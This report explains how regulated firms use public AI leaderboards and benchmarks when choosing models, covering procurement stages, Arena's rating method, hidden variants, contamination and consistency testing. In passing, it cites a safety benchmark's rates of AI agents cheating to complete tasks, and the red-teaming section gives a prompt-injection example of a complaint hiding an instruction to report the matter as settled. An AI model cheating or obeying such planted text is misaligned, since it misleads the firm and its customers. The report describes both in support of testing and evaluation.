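# How banks, insurers and hospitals use public AI leaderboards when choosing models

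## What happens between a public ranking and a regulated firm's choice of model?

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models. Some leaderboards rank models by test scores, others by the votes of people who compared two answers without knowing which model wrote them. Anyone can view the rankings for free, and vendors (companies that sell models or products built on them) use good results in their marketing. Possible buyers include banks, insurers and hospitals. Public authorities supervise these firms, whose mistakes can cost customers money or harm patients.

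A regulated firm has to buy an AI tool before it can use one, and the purchase involves lawyers, security staff, budget holders and the people who will use the tool. Sometimes another company has already picked the model. How much rankings matter depends partly on where in this process someone could use one.

### Models and the systems built on them

Most leaderboards are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to Aspen Digital's primer for journalists and policymakers, a benchmark typically consists of a set of prompts and a set of expected answers. Every model gets the same questions, so the scores are comparable. They are also narrow, and Aspen Digital warns that a system with a high score may do very badly if the tasks change even slightly.

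A benchmark usually tests a model, whereas a firm uses an AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed regulations, standards and policy documents. They found many definitions that blur the boundary between the two. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture (the structure those numbers sit in), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. Models are essential components of AI systems but do not become systems until someone adds parts such as a user interface. The European Commission applies this distinction to AI agents, which usually count as systems because they usually have an interface.

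In a bank, the model is one part of a larger system. Staff write standing instructions for the model and connect it to customer records. Filters block some outputs, and employees check others before they reach customers. A deployment is one firm's use of such a system for a particular task, with particular users and data. One model can therefore be used in hundreds of deployments that behave quite differently.

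Who is held responsible for a failure can depend on the components built around the model. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case about AlienChat, a chat application. The court convicted its developers of producing obscene material and held them at fault because components they had added to the system had caused the underlying model to produce the output.

### Four kinds of leaderboard

The simplest kind of leaderboard ranks models on one fixed test. A current example is HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets one attempt at each question, and a second language model checks whether the answer matches the reference answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, reports results for such tests both individually and in combination.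 *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) describes several fixed tests for medicine, including MedQA, which takes its questions from medical board exams in the United States, China and Taiwan.

A second approach relies on users' votes. On Arena, the best-known site, a visitor types a prompt and picks the better of two unnamed models' answers. A statistical model computes the ranking from these pairwise results, counting only votes cast before the models' names appear (Arena, *FAQ*). On 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model. In Arena's ranking for software and IT services, the lead was one point. The question at the top of the main table is which model is best at "everyday chat", and the voters are visitors who choose to take part.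 Arena makes money by selling evaluations to enterprises and AI labs, so it may rank some of its own customers.

Combined indices average several tests into one number. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index covers nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The company calls it the most useful single comparison of language models in existence, but says it may not apply directly to every use case. A buyer who wants summaries of long documents, for example, has little use for the quarter of the index that measures coding. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, accounts for 5% of the index, and a measure of how often models make up answers accounts for another 5%. The tests also change between versions. Version 4.1, announced in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), added a banking test set that version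 5.0.1 no longer includes, so two bankers who looked up the index six months apart would have seen scores based on different tests.

Safety rankings order models by their results on tests for harm, which cover properties such as privacy, fairness between groups and resistance to misuse. The security company Gray Swan launched one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks, on risks from chemical weapons to bias and data protection, and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Only 20 models have results on the cheating test and 54 on the chemical-weapons test, so a buyer cannot compare every candidate on every property. The news site InternetUA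 reports that the tracker is partly meant to help enterprises judge the risk of deploying a given model, and that most public data on model safety still come from the developers' own evaluations.

### A hypothetical purchase

Suppose a mid-sized bank receives 2,000 complaints a month and wants an assistant that summarises each one for the employee who will handle it. The bank and its figures are fictional, and real firms merge or reorder the steps.

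The head of complaints starts by writing down the need. A complaint may run to thirty pages of emails and call transcripts, and handlers lose time finding out what the customer wants. The evidence at this stage is the bank's own time records, old complaint files and handlers' accounts. The head of complaints and whoever holds the budget decide whether to go on. The project could end here if there is a cheaper remedy, such as a better complaint form, or if the compliance department objects to any automated reading of complaints. The same people should also decide which errors they will not tolerate. A clumsy sentence is harmless, but a summary that omits a customer's mention of unpayable debts could lead the bank to treat that person wrongly.

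The technology team then draws up a shortlist, since nobody can try 427 models, and a public ranking is most likely to enter at this step. Sayed and Schuldt propose an order for this work, using medicine as their example but intending it for other fields too. They begin with conditions that can rule a model out: the task, the model's size and running cost, the licence, and a check on bias and data privacy. They then consider problems that extra work could fix, such as missing languages or a lack of specialist knowledge. They use benchmark results and leaderboard positions only in the last stage, along with a trial of the remaining models on the buyer's own data. They add that the stages are not a strict order of importance. Their method is a recommendation and doesn't show what buyers actually do. A team in a hurry could instead take the top five models from a leaderboard and apply the other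 conditions afterwards.

Arena's table also lists costs, which can differ widely between models with similar ratings. In November 2026 Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rating of 1,498 and a median cost of one cent per task, while Claude Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1,502 and a median cost of 24 cents. If a complaint cost as much as a typical Arena task, the bank would pay $20 a month for Gemini and $480 for Claude. Complaints are longer than chat messages, so the real bills would be higher, but a bank might well ignore the difference at this volume. It would care more about whether its existing cloud supplier offers the model and which country the data would stay in. The technology lead and the purchasing department decide, and the purchase stops if no candidate meets the fixed conditions.

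The firm next checks the vendor, mostly by reading documents. The vendor supplies security certificates, contract terms and its vendor evaluation, meaning the tests that it ran or paid for. Lawyers, security staff and the data protection officer each read their part, and any of them can usually block the deal for reasons that no benchmark covers, even if the model tops every ranking. For example, the vendor might refuse to promise to keep customer data out of training, or it might reserve the right to replace the model without notice.

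Nobody has yet seen the assistant summarise one of the bank's complaints, so the bank now runs a local validation, a check on its own data. The assistant summarises 300 closed complaints, and experienced handlers compare each summary with the file. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because if one summary in a hundred had a serious fault, a sample of 300 would still contain no faulty summaries about one time in twenty. That fault rate would affect 20 complaints a month. The bank may add red-teaming, which NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that test AI, defines as adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in a complaint telling the assistant to report the matter as settled.

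The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates three levels of testing in its ARIA programme, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming tests it under hostile use, and field testing puts it in front of human users in realistic conditions. In the bank's case, only a field test with real handlers would show whether they stop opening the original file once they have a summary.

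Deployment-specific testing means testing the whole system on the task, users and data it will serve. The complaints team and the technology team can run it, but in a bank the decision often rests with model validation staff, who had no part in building or choosing the model and who judge whether it suits its intended use. They can stop the purchase if the errors exceed the limits that the head of complaints set at the start. They have no settled method to follow. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

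A committee or a senior manager who is accountable for the result decides whether to approve the model. Their file contains the validation report, the contract, the security review and perhaps a line on the model's public rank. They can refuse the model or approve it with conditions, such as requiring a handler to read the original complaint before rejecting it.

After launch, the bank monitors the assistant. Someone in the complaints department rereads a sample of summaries each month and tracks how many cases customers reopen. That person, or the risk department, can turn the assistant off. Monitoring is difficult, and NIST has published a separate report on it, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). Rankings can come up again at this stage, because a manager may ask to change models when a new one tops a leaderboard. The earlier test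 results would no longer apply, because changing the model changes the system.

### When the vendor has already chosen the model

Many firms never choose from a shortlist of models because they buy a finished product. For example, the bank's supplier of complaint-handling software might add a button that produces a summary. The bank then compares software suppliers on price, reputation and fit with its existing records, and need not look at a ranking. The supplier picked the model months earlier, perhaps after consulting a leaderboard and perhaps after running its own tests. It may use different models for short and long complaints, or change them with an update.

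The bank can still do the vendor checks, the test on old complaints, the approval and the monitoring. But it tests the product as a whole, and if the summaries are poor, it can only ask the supplier for a fix or change suppliers. A public score for the underlying model is weaker evidence here than for a bank that builds its own assistant, because the supplier's instructions and filters also shape the summaries, and the bank may not know what they are. Some public tests do assess whole applications. The glossary of NIST's ARIA report (2025) defines the "application" under evaluation as a system based on generative AI, so its testers also assess the components around the model.

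This makes it harder to find out whether regulated firms use leaderboards. A bank that studied the rankings and dismissed them would answer "no", and so would a bank whose software supplier chose the model. In the second case, a ranking may have strongly influenced the choice without the bank's staff knowing.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Few researchers have observed a bank, insurer or hospital choosing a model, so most of the evidence is indirect. The closest to direct observation is interviews with people who worked on the project, who can recount which models were considered, who proposed them and why some were rejected. But people tend to remember a messy choice as more orderly than it was. Interviewers also reach a few dozen people at most, usually ones willing to talk, so interviews can establish that a practice exists but are poor at showing how common it is.

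Surveys of executives reach hundreds of firms, but the percentages they report depend heavily on how the questions are worded. An executive who ticks "benchmarks" as a factor in choosing a model may mean a public leaderboard, the vendor's slides or a test the firm ran itself, and may have had no part in the choice. Many of these surveys also mix industries, so a figure for large companies in general may not apply to hospitals.

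Supervisors' surveys reach the right firms, because supervisors send them to the firms they oversee, and those firms have good reason to reply. Supervisors ask about their own concerns, such as how many AI uses a firm has, which outside suppliers it depends on and who is accountable, and may never ask how the firm arrived at its shortlist of models. Firms also know that their supervisor will read the answers, which gives them a motive to describe their controls as written rather than as practised.

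Published cases offer the most detail on testing. A hospital's journal article, for example, may report the number of patient records, the error rate and the threshold for going live. But published cases are not a representative sample, because firms write about projects that worked, vendors publish customer stories to sell their products, and purchases rejected at the security review are not made public. Even when a case doesn't mention a leaderboard, someone may have consulted one at the start.

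## Do buyers consult public leaderboards, and for what?

In interviews and surveys, technology staff in general say that some buyers consult leaderboards, mostly to cut a long list of models down to a few that they then test themselves. No published study appears to look specifically at how banks, insurers and hospitals use leaderboards. The evidence on them comes from a few people in studies that also cover other industries, and from a few accounts by or about individual institutions.

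A ranking could play three roles in a purchase. If the bank that wants an assistant to summarise complaints has its technology team test only models from Arena's top ten, the ranking is a filter. If the team tests four models on old complaints, finds two equally good and picks the higher-ranked one, the ranking is a tie-breaker. The team might also choose whatever model the bank's cloud supplier offers and then mention that model's high rank in the paper for the approval committee, in which case the ranking is used to justify the choice but had no influence on it.

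### Rankings as a first filter

The clearest report of filtering is *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It draws on a survey of 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and conversations with more than two dozen corporate buyers. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that companies increasingly use external benchmarks such as LM Arena (now Arena) as an initial filter. They compare this to the Magic Quadrant, the research firm Gartner's chart of competing software suppliers, which corporate buyers already know. The companies still relied on their own tests and their developers' opinions to evaluate models more closely. One executive said "we definitely look at the external benchmarks", but found it hard to choose without trials and feedback from employees.

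People who build AI products give a similar account. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Six of the 19 consulted benchmarks and leaderboards when they first chose a model, and a seventh used Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and leaderboards, to "narrow down my search". Nobody ran a full suite of standard benchmarks to evaluate a product in use, and one of the six called such suites "bordering on useless" for his product. Instead, the teams relied mostly on human judgement. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts in the field, and 12 started with "vibe checks", in which someone tries prompts and judges the answers by feel.

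One of the six was a software engineer who was building a speech system for healthcare, not buying one for a hospital. He said a single wrong word can negate an entire clinical report. None of the participants' products was identifiably for banking or insurance.

Even as a first filter, a leaderboard can exclude good models that the buyer's own tests might have picked. Those tests can expose a poor model that ranks highly, but a buyer who tests only the top ten will never test a good model ranked fortieth. A bank could unknowingly miss a small, cheap model that summarises complaints very well.

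### Low scores and high scores

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, and a poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to secure its use. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project.

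The groups valued benchmark scores differently. In academic research, a higher score was an achievement in itself, and one team lead said a paper will not get published if its method fails to beat the benchmark. Product staff had to consider what would happen once people used the model. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a model, or decide against launching it, because of a benchmark. A research scientist in a product role said he got "very nervous" when colleagues called a model ready to launch because of its benchmark scores. An engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. A venture capitalist in the sample said public benchmarking had become "like propaganda".

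It is less clear that low scores rule models out when a firm is buying. Several examples in the interviews concern developers who check whether a new version of their own model scores worse than the last one. A bank choosing among finished products from large vendors will find that nearly all score respectably, so low scores would rule out few of them. The software developer also said he hadn't seen a benchmark stop a launch either. The interviews covered benchmarks of every kind, including ones companies had built for themselves, so they provide little evidence about public leaderboards in particular.

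Few of the 19 interviewees had a visible connection to a regulated field. One was a nurse and another was a doctoral student researching benchmarks for medical AI, who had found that multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to performance in clinical settings. None of the listed job titles indicates work at a bank or an insurer, though some of the engineers could have worked for one. Hardy and colleagues also warn that people may describe their own practice flatteringly, and that few interviewees had decided against using benchmarks.

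Specialists in financial AI agree with the product staff. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) accept benchmarks for comparing and selecting models but argue that no financial firm should approve a system on benchmark results alone. They work for Prometeia, which validates AI applications for financial institutions, so they know the field but also have a commercial interest in more validation. This is a position paper and does not report how banks choose models.

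### Buyers who can't interpret the scores

For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how the city chooses language models. Even the technically skilled interviewees found existing leaderboards hard to use, and interviewees struggled to connect a score with their own work. In the paper's example, a policymaker who wants to know whether a model can draft letters to citizens learns almost nothing from its score of 88% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

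The same people said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the top model and pass over others that might do the job equally well and fit the city's values better. The two findings are compatible, because people who don't understand the scores can still see which one is highest. The city responded by publishing its own overview of more than 30 models, none of which was best on everything. The overview turns the technical results into simple ratings and also covers cost, energy use and bias.

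The interviewees were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody observed them choosing a model. Amsterdam is also a public authority, with priorities that a bank may not share. But lawyers and budget holders at a bank would probably find the scores just as hard to interpret, and could be just as tempted to choose the highest-ranked models.

The top models on a leaderboard can have nearly equal ratings. *Comparing Large Language Models*, which two data scientists at the London Stock Exchange Group wrote in late 2024, explains how to convert Arena ratings into the chance that a voter prefers one model's answer to another's. A 50-point lead corresponds to a 57% chance. By the same formula, Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead in November 2026 corresponds to about 51%, so the lead alone gives a buyer little reason to choose it over the runner-up.

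In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers and report that all of them distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough aids. Seven knew that companies can tune a model to do well on a fixed test. One researcher treated the ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a starting assumption to check later. Other people's recommendations, however, were the main influence on model choice for seven of the eight.

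The paradox looks weaker in the detailed counts than in the paper's title. Five of the eight interviewees knew little or nothing of leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using one as a filter. All eight were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, several of them acquaintances of the interviewer, and they could switch models without asking a purchasing department. Their most common request, made by seven of them, was for leaderboards to show what each model costs, which Arena's table now does.

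### Price, suppliers and habit

Andreessen Horowitz's next survey helps explain why a ranking may have limited influence, though it did not measure leaderboard use. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at large companies, 15% of them in financial services and 10% in healthcare. They found that 81% of the companies were using or testing three or more model families; less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. A company that uses one model for coding and another for customer support has less need to know which model is best overall, though it may still look up rankings for each task.

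About 65% of the executives also preferred products from established suppliers when these were available, because they trusted those suppliers, could connect the products to existing systems and found the purchase simpler. The figure covers finished applications such as Microsoft's Copilot, so it doesn't show that 65% would choose a model that way. But it suggests that many purchases are made without comparing models.

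When buyers in the 2025 survey did compare models, they gave security and cost more weight relative to accuracy than they had before. One executive said that all the models now performed well enough for most tasks, so price mattered much more. Others had bought ChatGPT for their staff because employees already loved it. Changing models had also become harder, because companies had written pages of instructions for one model and would have to rewrite and retest them for another. Those companies had good reason to keep their current model even when a new one topped a leaderboard.

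The 2026 report discloses that Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, which led in the survey. For this reason, the report checks the survey results against outside data. The participants were not a random sample. A survey company picked them from its own database, and the report warns that they may over-represent companies that are advanced in AI.

The survey also included very few people from regulated industries. Of its 100 respondents, 15 worked in financial services and ten in healthcare. If 12 of the 15 in financial services had said they used leaderboards, the true share in the industry could plausibly lie between 52% and 96%, even with a random sample. The range for healthcare would be wider still.

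### Evidence from regulated firms

The closest thing to an account from inside a regulated firm is *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), written by an employee of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The paper proposes a way for a bank to use public benchmarks to rank models for its own work. The method sorts 452 benchmarks by the kind of work they test, such as processing information, and links those kinds of work to 38 areas of banking. This produces a separate ranking for each area, such as customer management or regulatory compliance.

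Hudson weights each benchmark by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how well the benchmark still separates the best models, what share of recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054 and hardly affects the ranking, even though it separates the best models very well. Hudson acknowledges that a specialised compliance test that few vendors report would get a low weight for the same reason. There is little public evidence on compliance work in any case, and Hudson treats the rankings for it as a weak signal.

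The method produces a shortlist, and the buyer then chooses from it using a test written for the particular task. Hudson argues for starting with public scores because a bank can't run its own tests on a model until the supplier has passed security checks and signed agreements on data. The bank may have no relationship with many of the suppliers, and repeating these steps for every new release would overwhelm the staff who do the checking.

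This argument suggests that regulated firms may have more reason than other buyers to filter by public scores, since each extra candidate costs them more. But it's a proposal, and Hudson states that the paper's rankings and applications do not necessarily represent the bank's procurement decisions. The paper therefore shows only that someone at a large bank considers this a sensible use of public scores.

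Other accounts from finance suggest that leaderboards play a smaller role. *How to judge your model*, by Evident, a company that tracks AI in banking, reports that banks are building their own evaluations for specific uses. One reason, according to Evident's *Model dating game*, is that a model that improves by 25% on a niche test of computer use may be no better at finding the terms of a credit agreement. The two data scientists at the London Stock Exchange Group, which supplies financial data, wrote that their team used Arena to follow broad trends in AI. They also said that a development team "would be forgiven for defaulting to" one of three models because of their overall performance and popularity.

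McLeod Health, an American health system, used a public list of products, rather than of AI models, to narrow its choices. In February 2024 it began looking for software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. According to *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, its staff started with the vendors listed on KLAS and AVIA, two services that healthcare executives consult about technology. They dropped vendors that raised concerns about data security, finances or the ability to serve a large organisation. McLeod tested the remaining four vendors' products in simulated patient visits before running a 90-day pilot.

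Larger surveys of these industries focus on other questions. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* draws on Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks, which covers subjects such as staffing, governance and validation. Respondents in *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* rated accuracy and consistent answers as the most important qualities in a model for healthcare, but the ratings don't show where they would look for evidence of accuracy.

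### Filter, tie-breaker or justification?

The evidence best supports the idea that buyers use leaderboards as a filter. Executives, product builders and some researchers describe using rankings this way, in studies with different methods and samples. But most of these people worked outside regulated firms, and the studies don't establish how many buyers filter by rank or how strictly they do it. For example, a team that glances at Arena and then adds two models a colleague recommended filters much more loosely than a team that tests only the top five.

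There is almost no evidence that buyers use leaderboards as a tie-breaker. Nobody in these studies describes testing two models, finding them equally good and then choosing by rank. When the executives in the 2025 survey saw little difference between models, they looked at the price. The Amsterdam staff thought raw scores might lead them to skip the comparison and take the top model.

Justification is the hardest role to study, because few people will tell an interviewer that they chose first and found the reasons later. The nearest evidence comes from van der Maden and colleagues' interviews with product builders. One data scientist picked a measure of accuracy because colleagues could grasp a single number, even if they didn't know how to calculate it. A designer talked about making "data backed cases" for continued funding. Both were using their own teams' results, though a public rank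 would serve the same purpose. Regulated firms have a further motive, because they must explain their choices to validators and supervisors. Hudson lists a bank's ability to trace its shortlist to public evidence as an advantage. That is good practice if the evidence shaped the shortlist, but a file that someone put together afterwards could look much the same.

Usage data cannot separate the three roles. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) combines data from January 2025 to September 2026 on Arena's ratings and on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Even if highly rated models attracted more traffic, this would not show that anyone had looked at the ratings, because a good model tends to attract both votes and customers.

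Dated purchase files from a bank, insurer or hospital would be more useful. If the firm used a ranking as a filter, the file would show that it never tested the low-ranked models. If it used the ranking as a tie-breaker, the rank would appear after the test results. If the rank first appeared in the paper for the approval committee, the firm probably used it to justify a choice it had already made.

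## How well does a public ranking predict performance in use?

A buyer who shortlists models by rank assumes that higher-ranked models will do better at the buyer's own work. The ranking is fairly trustworthy when two models' scores are far apart and close to meaningless when they differ by a few points. There is much less evidence on whether a high rank predicts better performance in a bank, an insurer or a hospital, and the results of the best study, on medical advice, are discouraging.

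### How votes become ratings

An Arena rating is a prediction about votes. The chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(-(R_A - R_B)/400))

If model A leads model B by 20 points, voters should prefer A in about 53 of 100 comparisons, because 1 / (1 + 10^(-20/400)) is about 0.53. A lead of 400 points would mean odds of ten to one in A's favor. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the gaps between ratings.

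A program chooses the ratings whose predictions best fit the recorded votes. This method, called the Bradley-Terry model, is also used in sports rankings, and it can compare AI models that have never been compared directly. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 60% of its comparisons with C, each gap is about 70 points. A therefore leads C by about 140 points, which gives A a predicted win rate of 69%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this only works if the votes are a fair sample, if preferences carry over from one pair to the next in this way, and if some path of comparisons connects every pair of models.

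Voters often have no preference. Arena also publishes a ranking that excludes ties, and the leading models have about a quarter fewer votes in it, so roughly one comparison in four ends without a winner.

### Small leads and small samples

In mid-November 2026 the top model on Arena's text ranking had a rating of 1,526, plus or minus 10 points, and the second had 1,522, plus or minus 5. Arena also lists the range of ranks consistent with the votes for each model. That range was 1st to 3rd for both leaders, 4th to 21st for the model ranked 10th, and 9th to 50th for the model ranked 24th, which was new and had about 4,000 votes.

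A buyer who tests only the top ten therefore excludes models rated almost as highly as some of those tested. The tenth model had 1,497 points and the eleventh 1,496, which by the formula gives the tenth a 50.1% chance of beating the eleventh. Counting the leader, 35 models were within 50 points of the top rating, close enough that voters would prefer the leader to any of the others at most 57% of the time. A cut-off of 50 points below the leader would have kept the 25 of these models that a cut-off at tenth place would have dropped.

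Singh and colleagues showed that chance alone can produce a gap in scores. In March 2025 they submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena twice under different names, without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the two margins of error overlap, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. Arena is right, and a buyer could easily have mistaken that 17-point gap for a difference in quality.

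When models have few votes, changing a handful can change their order. The leader in mid-November had 4,273 votes, and by the rating formula, turning about 25 of its wins into losses would have erased its four-point lead. Rankings for a single language or subject are much easier to change. In Arena's French ranking of 21 December 2025, a Baidu model was first with 179 votes, a margin of error of 47 points and a possible rank from 1st to 38th. It led by one point, and changing one vote from a win to a loss would have lowered its rating by about four points. An insurer that serves French speakers would naturally look at the French ranking instead of the general one, even though the French ranking is less reliable.

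### Private variants

Singh and colleagues' main complaint was about which results are made public. They combined data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. From January to March 2025 they also collected 5,800 randomly sampled comparisons from the site to look for unreleased models that vendors were testing under temporary names. They found ten from Google, none from academic labs, and 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

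A vendor that tests many variants and publishes only the best one benefits from luck. Every rating contains some error, and the highest of several ratings is likely to be one that error has raised. If a vendor submitted ten identical models, each with a margin of error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about eight points too high.

The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and reported large gains, but their figures conflict. One passage gives about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Arena replied that the result depended on how much variation Singh and colleagues chose to put into the simulation. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

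Arena's figure for the gain from luck alone is more believable, since it is close to what the margins of error imply. Larger gains need variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a bigger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena approves of vendors using its votes to find their best model, which is reasonable as long as they then sell that model. But even an 11-point gain matters to a buyer who goes by rank, since in mid-November 2026 it would have lifted the tenth model to fourth place.

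The model that is ranked may differ from the one that is released, as happened with Llama 4. In an April 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version. A bank that had picked Llama 4 for its original rank would have installed a different model from the one voters liked.

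Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several people who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena and began the study after noticing that its model appeared in few comparisons. Arena earns money from AI labs.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy since 30 April 2026, a model tested before release keeps a "preliminary" score until enough new votes come in. A vendor that gets a score published shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had quietly stopped appearing in comparisons, when the official list had 47. But Arena did not adopt their central proposals to publish the score of every variant and limit how many a vendor can test at once. Vendors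 may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like.

### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on a test's questions can repeat the answers without being able to do the work, a problem researchers call contamination. It affects fixed tests most, because their questions circulate online for years. Outsiders can rarely measure it, since vendors seldom publish their training data.

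Singh and colleagues measured a milder effect, the benefit of training on questions like those in the test. They trained a model on different mixtures of data while keeping the total amount of training fixed. With no Arena conversations in the mixture, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts. With 70% Arena conversations, it won 49.9%. Vendors whose models appear often on Arena collect many such conversations, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of them. Arena answered that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the results may not carry over to human votes. That limits what the experiment shows, but the model still got much better at one test while improving little on other tasks.

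The usual remedy is to keep questions secret. Sayed and Schuldt report that MedHELM, a set of medical tests run by Stanford, keeps 14 of its 35 benchmarks private and requires approval for another seven. But outsiders then can't check the answers, as they did with Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. A model that got all the physics right would have scored about 84% on those questions, and a model that reproduced the mistakes could have scored higher. The researchers reported the errors to the organisers.

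### Saturated tests and consistent answers

A test stops being useful for ranking once every good model passes it. This is called saturation, and it happened to MMLU, the general-knowledge test, when the leading models all scored above 90%. The Open LLM Leaderboard, an early ranking of openly available models, had to replace several of its tests for the same reason, according to Sayed and Schuldt. A buyer who compares two models on a saturated test will conclude that they are equally good, which may be wrong.

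Testing whether models get easy questions right every time is one way to separate them again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 questions that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The Google researchers put each question to 18 models six times. They calculated accuracy on a single try and the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

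The table gives both results for eight of the models, along with Arena ratings from 22 November 2026.

| Model | Arena rating | Correct on one try | Correct 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not in top 15 | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
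| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,498 | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,502 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when the models must be right every time. Consistency matters a lot to the bank with the complaints assistant, because two customers who describe the same problem in slightly different words should get equally good summaries.

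Ranking the 18 models by consistency instead of single-try accuracy barely changes their order, though. Only two pairs of neighbours swap places. Someone who used the accuracy scores to decide which of two models was better would nearly always have been right, but would have misjudged how much better it was.

Arena's ratings agree less well with these results. Among the seven models in the table that have Arena ratings, the three Gemini 4 models lead on both measures. But OpenAI made four of the six most consistent models in Kelly and colleagues' study and had none in Arena's top 15. Some of the newest models may not have been on Arena yet. The Arena ranking is also for text, whereas more than half of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* include an image, and errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. A bank that processes only typed complaints should care less about these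 errors than one that processes scanned forms and charts.

Kelly and colleagues also found that about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half from questions it got right on only some attempts. A buyer who tests a model once on each old case will catch the first kind of error but miss many of the second.

A model's performance also depends on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the researchers lowered the amount of reasoning it does before answering. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, the score fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Rankings usually show models at high settings, which cost more and take longer, so those scores don't reflect the performance a firm gets if it lowers the setting to save money.

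These are still simple questions, and the researchers chose them because earlier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had failed some of them. Individual volunteers answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had already removed any that fewer than three of four volunteers could solve.

### From benchmarks to banking work

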